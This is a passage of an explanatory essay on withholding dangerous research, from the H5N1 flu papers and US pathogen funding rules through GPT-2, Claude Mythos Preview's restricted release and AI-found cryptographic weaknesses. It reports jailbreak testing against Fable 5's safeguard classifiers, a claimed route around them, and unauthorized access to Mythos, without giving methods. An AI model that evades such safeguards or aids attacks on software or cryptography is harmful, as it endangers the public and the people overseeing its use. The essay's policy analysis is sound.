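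Redaction would also have kept the details from fewer people than the board hoped. Fouchier had already spoken publicly about the work. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, wanted much stricter control of such experiments, but he told Scientific American in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that restricting the papers would achieve little because many flu researchers had seen them. Participants in Geneva thought knowledgeable scientists could easily work out the missing parts, because neither group had used new techniques.

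Redaction might still have stopped a less skilled person. Gottron and Shea note that even a reader with the full methods would have needed considerable additional knowledge to repeat the work, so the withheld details would have mattered most to people who were competent but not expert. Nobody on either side estimated how many such people there were or how many of them might want to cause a pandemic.

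### The Dutch export licence

While the Americans were changing their minds, the Dutch government was still blocking Fouchier's paper. European rules require a licence to export information with possible weapons uses, and Dutch officials counted sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export. Fouchier believed the exemption for basic research covered his work. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reports that he said at first he would publish without a licence, though a government spokeswoman warned that he could face six years in prison and a fine of $102,000.

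Once *Science* had the revised paper, the First Amendment would protect its right to print it, so the Dutch government could prevent publication only by stopping Fouchier from submitting it. He applied for an export licence under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center then sued to establish that scientists did not need export licences to publish. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to sue over. Arms Control Law dates the decision to 15 July, but slides from a UN meeting that August (hosted by UNODA, 2021) give 22 June. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence.

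Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had been inconsistent. He called the work basic research when discussing export law, but elsewhere he described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. The government's position was also odd because, by van der Bruggen's reading, Fouchier would formally have needed no licence to publish in a Dutch journal, although anyone in the world could have read the article within minutes.

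Fouchier had also helped advise on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, adopted in 2007, and believed his experiments complied with it. Van der Bruggen did not find this strange, because the code included a duty to think about misuse but no rules on which experiments to avoid. The Academy later proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult. The government declined in October 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise.

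### From papers to funding

The H5N1 dispute pushed American policy from controlling papers towards controlling experiments. On 29 March 2012, the day the board reconvened, the government published rules for dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. Agencies had to review work they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including H5N1. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) describes how agencies could respond to a serious risk by classifying the research or ending its funding. In 2014 the government also required universities and other institutions to screen such work.

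In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House also paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposed research that might create more dangerous pandemic viruses. A 2024 policy combined these rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

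On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came more than fourteen months after the order and replaces all the earlier frameworks. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, among other outcomes, if the experiments could seriously damage society. An independent body must review proposals that come close to this definition. The H5N1 experiments would probably not get federal funding if scientists proposed them today.

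The new policy includes an "information hazard" among the harms that can put a project in the prohibited class, but its requirements for publishing are much weaker. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "should consider" extra review for risky manuscripts. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The policy does not restrict most purely computational work, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, though it creates a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. It does not set up a system for sharing withheld details with vetted scientists, which every member of the board had wanted in 2012.

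The policy focuses on funding, which avoids having to contain a result that people already know about. But it also requires officials to predict which experiments will turn out to be dangerous. Fouchier's group had gone through safety reviews before it began, and was surprised when the virus spread through the air. The new rules therefore require researchers to stop and report if their work unexpectedly becomes dangerous.

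Scientists had mixed reactions to the policy. Even some who wanted tighter rules feared that its vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Infectious disease experts warned in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the limits could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. The policy also sets conflicting deadlines for agencies to issue guidance. One passage gives them 120 days, which ended in November 2026, while another gives them 180, which will end in January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

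### Two later cases of withheld data

In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. They thought no existing antitoxin worked well against it, so they published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence and planned to release the sequence once a treatment existed. Unlike the H5N1 researchers, they made this choice before publication and had a clear condition for ending the secrecy.

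The California group withheld the sequence because it believed the toxin was new and untreatable, which turned out to be wrong. Federal scientists made the genome public in late 2014, and tests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it. The group's caution was reasonable given what it believed, but keeping the sequence secret made it harder for other laboratories to check that belief.

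By 2025 biologists had a working version of the system that the government had failed to build in 2012. That October *Science* published a study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, on the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The team used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, without making any of them, and found that the software missed many of the new versions. They told manufacturers, screening companies and officials and helped to develop a fix before publishing, about two years after the discovery. The improved software still missed about 3 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

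The paper describes the weakness and the fix, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and some of the code. Researchers can apply to it for access, and its staff check who they are and why they want the material. More sensitive files have stricter conditions. Microsoft gave the organization money to keep the service running.

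This was an easier case than H5N1. The people who most needed the details worked at fairly few screening companies, whereas the flu data might have been useful to health officials in any country with poultry. Also, a private organization, unlike a federal agency, doesn't have to answer freedom-of-information requests. Above all, the authors arranged access before they published, so the journal never had to choose between printing everything and printing nothing. The drawback is that one small non-profit decides which outsiders can fully check the result.

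## AI models announced but held back: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In a restricted release, an AI developer announces a model but gives access only to selected users. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2 because it feared a flood of fake text. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because the model was very good at hacking.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, but even on familiar subjects only about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training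 code, but published a technical paper and a much smaller version.

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped that holding the model back would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to discuss what such models would mean. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. In February, OpenAI released a version with 124 million. In May it released one with 355 million, began sharing the largest versions with selected partners, and adopted a policy of staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full release to 5 November.

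By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Yet nobody had publicly released a copy of the full-size model. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release one, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of their own text generator. The delay lasted partly because other laboratories chose to cooperate, as American physics journals had in 1940. Others released larger language models that autumn, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to complete a test of the staged approach.

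In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not found anyone doing so. The lack of observed misuse was reassuring about the smaller versions, which anyone could download, but it was much weaker evidence about the full model because few people had been able to misuse it.

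The delay gave researchers time to study fake text, but it did not produce a good defence against it. A software patch can't stop people from believing fake text, so OpenAI put much of its effort into detection. Its detector recognized about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a useful system might need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If one message in a hundred came from a machine, and the detector misjudged 5 per cent of both human and machine messages, then out of 10,000 messages it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 written by humans. OpenAI released the full model partly because readers found its text only slightly more credible than the August version's, at 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale.

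Most researchers had to wait nine months for the full GPT-2 model, but they could test the smaller versions, read the paper and, if they had enough computing power, build their own model. Outsiders could therefore check most of what OpenAI said about GPT-2's abilities.

Some AI researchers thought the caution was smart, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. OpenAI insisted that it was running an important experiment in handling high-stakes research. It also openly doubted the decision and admitted that others could copy the model, which would be odd for a pure stunt. But GPT-2 got a lot of attention, and the harm OpenAI had warned about did not appear during the experiment, so the charge was easy to repeat the next time a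 developer announced that it was holding a model back.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

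An attacker who finds a software flaw still needs an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Anthropic's previous best on flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already fixed. The older model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and found working ones the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give this improvement as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

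Anthropic wanted defenders to start repairing important software before other developers had similar models. It expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first if developers released them carelessly. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the dangerous uses. Anthropic did not expect its lead to last. On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model for a small set of companies.

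Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview's abilities at length but said little about most of the flaws. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of them, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes, or fingerprints, of the documents that describe the flaws. Nobody can work back from a hash to the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can compute the hash again and see whether it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had the document when it published the hash and has not changed it since. Until then, readers cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever maintains the software, so flaws it has not yet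 reported have no deadline.

### Who got access

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

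*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledged on 2 June that the first group contained few organizations from power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic added about 150 members in more than 15 countries at the same time. Starting with the big software makers was sensible, because a hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows even if the hospital doesn't have the model. But hospitals and waterworks also run specialized software that the big companies don't maintain. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

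Some people may have used Mythos without authorization. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the programme, and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to Arab News' summary of the report, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

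Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the forum users had apparently gained access to the model before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's civilian networks. If the report is accurate, the restriction failed on its first day, though the users seem to have done little harm.

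### Checking the claims

Security experts liked the principle of the restricted release more than the evidence that came with it. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), called the release in many respects the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged, but complained about how little information the public had been given. A critic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* wrote that "it smells overhyped to me", because outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know what part humans had played. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, criticized the 244-page system card, Anthropic's main technical document on the model, for giving neither a count of the newly discovered flaws nor a false-positive rate.

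Anthropic had some outside confirmation. Security contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports and, in 89 per cent of them, gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had. But Anthropic had hired the contractors, and it sent them the most severe findings first, so the sample may not represent the thousands of other findings.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, judged the model "a step up over previous frontier models", with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* noted that the model could not yet reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. Although the public could not use the model, the government's tests made the basic claim more credible than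 Anthropic's word alone.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of skill at exploiting flaws, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI explained that some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and that several tests had become too easy to separate the two.

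Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But defenders were suddenly spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw in a given piece of code is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

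Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Epoch AI thought the capabilities were more than hype. Even this review depended partly on Anthropic, since some of the scores came from the company or from firms it had given access to.

The publicity objection was therefore weaker for Mythos than for GPT-2, but it still applied. The model's ability to exploit flaws had made a real jump, which gave Anthropic reason to be cautious. The thousands of newly found flaws, which made the headlines, were harder to interpret because they reflected spending as well as skill. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to like the arrangement. It introduced the model to some of the world's largest technology companies, which would pay more than twice what Anthropic later charged for the model's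 successor once their free credits ran out. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to complaints that his video about the model had been too alarmist and put himself at "50/50" on the question.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers had been told of 1,596 flaws by early June and had fixed 97 of them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy about the data" and called it a big problem that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details.

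Five months later, the share of flaws fixed had doubled but was still small. Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. A patch protects only the people who install it. These figures include flaws found by other Claude models. The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real.

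Human reviewers could not keep up with the reports. In April, Anthropic planned for contractors to check every report before it went to a maintainer, and promised to announce any change beforehand. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The security company VulnCheck argued in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's open-source scanner was shifting the checking onto maintainers, and reported that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

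VulnCheck also counted only 217 fixes, based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's own figures and found only part of the criticism justified. Outsiders can measure only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find a flaw in its own software and quietly fixes it, the fix never appears in the ledger. The public figures therefore understate how much the programme helped, by an amount outsiders can't determine.

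The head start gave defenders hundreds of known fixes and an unknown number of private ones. It also left Anthropic with a list of thousands of possible flaws that nobody had repaired, and that list would be very valuable to a thief. Without the restriction, attackers could have used the same model to find many of those flaws themselves.

### Claude Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not built safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model generally, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were now robust enough. The most likely explanation for the change is that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. It said it had made them stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner.

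Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. The public could use the model for most purposes, but Anthropic still reserved its hacking ability for selected defenders.

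Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, and did not find one. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably could not prevent such tricks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them.

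Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could comply only by shutting both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. Anthropic was objecting to being asked to accept a claim without the details, much as it had earlier asked the public to accept its claims about Mythos.

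The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. The government had already let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of approved organizations. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and qualifying security teams can apply for these tiers.

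## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

The flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in software were mostly programmers' mistakes, which other programmers could correct. An encryption method can also fail because its mathematics is weaker than anyone thought, and then everyone who uses it has to switch to another. In the second half of 2026, AI models began to find mathematical weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic published two sets of results, in July and November. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found more weaknesses and would not publish their methods.

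### HAWK and a weakened AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. It is a form of post-quantum cryptography, meaning it is designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if they become powerful enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards in the United States, was considering HAWK as a future standard, and the scheme had survived two years of expert review.

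Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage fees, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For the smallest version of the scheme, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. But HAWK's designers would have to double its key size to restore the intended security, which would remove much of the reason for choosing it. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly managed the project.

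The second result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 and computers now use almost everywhere. The version Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, again for about $100,000. The attack does not work on the full cipher. Nobody could carry it out even on seven rounds, because the defender would have to encrypt about 40 million trillion trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

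Academic cryptographers took the HAWK attack more seriously. It damaged a scheme that had a fair chance of becoming a standard, and it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, so human reviewers could have found it with existing tools. It also came with working code, so anyone can check it by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is only theoretical, and although the model produced it in about a week, two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

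Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June. It also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published both papers in full and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. It mentioned several further attacks on weakened ciphers but withheld the details because it was still checking them. Anthropic and researchers at three universities also released tests of how well AI models break ciphers.

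In the same post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences for systems in use. It thought academia, government and industry should work out the answer together. But the government and a few companies settled the first such case privately.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's new post-quantum standards use it. An unreleased version of Claude had found a new theoretical attack on some of the underlying mathematics. The attack would require a quantum computer.

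Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also told the government. Those cryptographers later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members review such discoveries and advise researchers on how to disclose them. For *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, Shao (2026) interviewed five members. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University said running the attack would take something "like a computer much larger than the observable universe". Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who co-led the team behind two of NIST's standards, thought researchers might improve the attack, but that it was too far from practical use for anyone to name a single breakthrough that would make it practical.

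Stephens-Davidowitz still took the papers seriously, because they contained algorithmic ideas that cryptographers had not known about and had only begun to understand. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a similar assessment from Anthropic, which said that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the kind used in the standards.

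### The December warnings

Two days later the government announced a different set of findings. Most of what the public knows about them came out within a week, after months of private discussion:

- In the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help unlock encryption, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.
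- In October Anthropic stopped its AI cryptography research, and in November Google largely did the same.
- On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to hurry their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA and two other agencies also issued a calmer statement to the public.
- On 3 December NIST published a short statement, bitcoin fell sharply, and the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause.
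- On 5 December the two companies confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses.
- On 6 December Reuters reported that Google had paused too, and that the NSA was considering rules for any future research.

The two official statements of 2 December gave different impressions of how urgent the threat was. The NSA notice told operators to "immediately accelerate" and said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. It described the AI discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The joint statement by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director opened with praise for American technology. It said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the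 affected cryptography.

Both statements can be true. The notice was for people who guard military and intelligence secrets. Some of those secrets will still matter in decades, so a message that a foreign agency records today could do harm long after it was sent. Most people have less to lose from an old message. But neither statement shows how serious the AI discoveries are on their own, because the NSA described them and quantum computing together as a significant threat.

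Experts mostly urged calm. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories, which he considered a strategic priority and not an emergency. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, was more concerned, however, and told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that an NSA warning like this was "quite rare" and had surprised him.

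The lattice papers made the warnings harder to understand. On Monday a leading AI company said it was less confident in the mathematics behind the new standards, and on Wednesday the NSA told people to move to those standards faster. Anyone who thought the two announcements were about the same discovery would have concluded the NSA was giving bad advice.

NIST's statement of 3 December only partly cleared this up. NIST said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in the post-quantum standards. Christopher Soghoian, an independent expert on security and privacy, pointed out that the statement seemed to refer to the published lattice work and did not address the secret findings. Soghoian (2026) added in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST had not linked to the statement from its home page.

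The British government provided some outside confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The centre also said that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use other than the lattice ones, and that it posed no immediate threat. These statements make it unlikely that the companies were exaggerating to get attention. But the centre had learned of the discovery from the NSA, and it is not publicly known whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves.

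Anthropic and OpenAI did not comment until 5 December, when they wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. In July, Anthropic had released tests to help other researchers study models' ability to attack cryptography.

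### The fall in bitcoin

Bitcoin depends on cryptography to stop people from spending other people's coins, and its price fell at once. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports that it traded as low as $50,926 on 3 December. Losing positions worth more than $2.2 billion in various cryptocurrencies were closed out within 24 hours. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed much of the selling to fears about cryptography after the NSA's call. By early 5 December, bitcoin was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). It recovered to around $46,500 by 7 December.

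These figures imply that bitcoin had already lost more than a quarter of its value between 4 November and the NSA's warning, so the warning does not explain the whole fall. Rumours that an AI company had broken a major encryption standard were spreading on social media before the agencies spoke, and *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the currency as weak even before the news.

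Some of the selling was rational. A bank can order its engineers to change its encryption, but bitcoin has no central management, so many independent participants have to agree on an upgrade. Standard Chartered cited this risk when it halved its forecast for bitcoin's price in 2027 to $100,000. Investors could reasonably worry about it without knowing what the AI models had found.

The fall shows a drawback of existence disclosure when the developer gives no sense of scale. People learned that some cryptography was weaker than they had thought, but not which cryptography or how much weaker, so they had to guess. Tangermann cites a warning from Axios that the AI industry has a growing "cry wolf problem" because its messages keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. Fairness was also a problem, because everyone the companies or the government briefed before 2 December knew something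 that could move a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### A faster move to new encryption

The December warnings sped up a migration that governments had already begun because of quantum computers. In June President Trump had signed an executive order that gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, but their most important systems had to change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031. Operators of national security systems also faced a deadline of 1 January under the NSA's standards, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

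Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also sped up their plans. NIST said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call the day it came out.

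The best argument for how the companies handled the case is that people could protect their systems without knowing the withheld method. They only needed to know what to replace and what to replace it with. The post-quantum standards already existed, so the government could tell people to adopt them without explaining what was wrong with the old standards.

The NSA told operators to give priority to the hardware and digital signatures that devices use to check their built-in software, because these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. NIST told organizations to put high-risk and critical systems first. But neither agency named the affected algorithms. An organization with thousands of devices can't replace everything at once, so knowing which methods were weakest would help it decide which critical systems to upgrade first. The NSA also told operators to find and remove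 several methods it does not currently approve for national security systems. Matishak and Martin note that it did not say anyone had broken or weakened them, so the list is an unreliable guide to the secret findings. Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will attempt something like the year 2000 upgrades without the years of planning and testing, and that hurried changes will take down important systems.

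### Why Anthropic published twice and then withheld

Nobody was relying on HAWK or seven-round AES when Anthropic published its attacks, so the papers put no one's data at risk. NIST runs public competitions so that researchers can find weaknesses before anyone deploys a scheme. Publishing the HAWK result also let NIST consider it before choosing a standard.

Lattice cryptography was a harder case because people were already using it. Anthropic justified publishing on the grounds that the attack was far from practical. It would require a quantum computer beyond anything physically plausible, and the outside cryptographers who saw the papers before publication agreed. Publishing let many more researchers test the standards while organizations were still adopting them. The remaining risk was that somebody would build on the new ideas to develop a stronger attack, though the people who defend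 the standards can also build on them.

The December findings, by contrast, affect cryptography that protects the internet now. If someone published a practical attack on it, no single company could fix the problem, because browsers, banks, phones and government systems would all have to change. Even a perfect upgrade would not protect messages that an adversary had already recorded. Publication could therefore do irreversible harm, whereas the companies can withhold the findings now and still publish them later. Judge Warren reasoned in much the same way in the *Progressive* case, but the danger here is better documented, since two companies and two governments agree that the weaknesses are real.

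The companies have not explained how withholding the method fits with their assurance that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The lattice results were not an immediate threat either, and Anthropic published those. Most likely, the December findings are closer to practical use than the lattice results, or the companies are less sure how far away practical use is. VandeHei's account supports this. He reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, publishing the method would give others a starting point, so withholding it makes sense even though nobody can use it today.

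The government's involvement may also have affected how much the companies published. In July Anthropic discussed its results with officials and published them in full. In December the two companies described "close consultation on what to disclose and when", and the NSA made the first public announcement, sooner than the companies had expected. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies would have published more if they had decided alone.

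### The pause and the proposed rules

The NSA also tried to stop companies from finding more weaknesses. According to Faisal's summary of the *New York Times* report (*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026), the agency wanted each company to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

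The same two people told Reuters that the NSA had shown AI companies possible rules. People in the industry would need government security clearances to do sensitive cryptographic work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether the government would make these rules compulsory, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The NSA's review scheme for academic papers in the 1980s, by comparison, was voluntary.

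If clearances were required, companies that employ cryptographers from all over the world would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, leaving them unable to read it.

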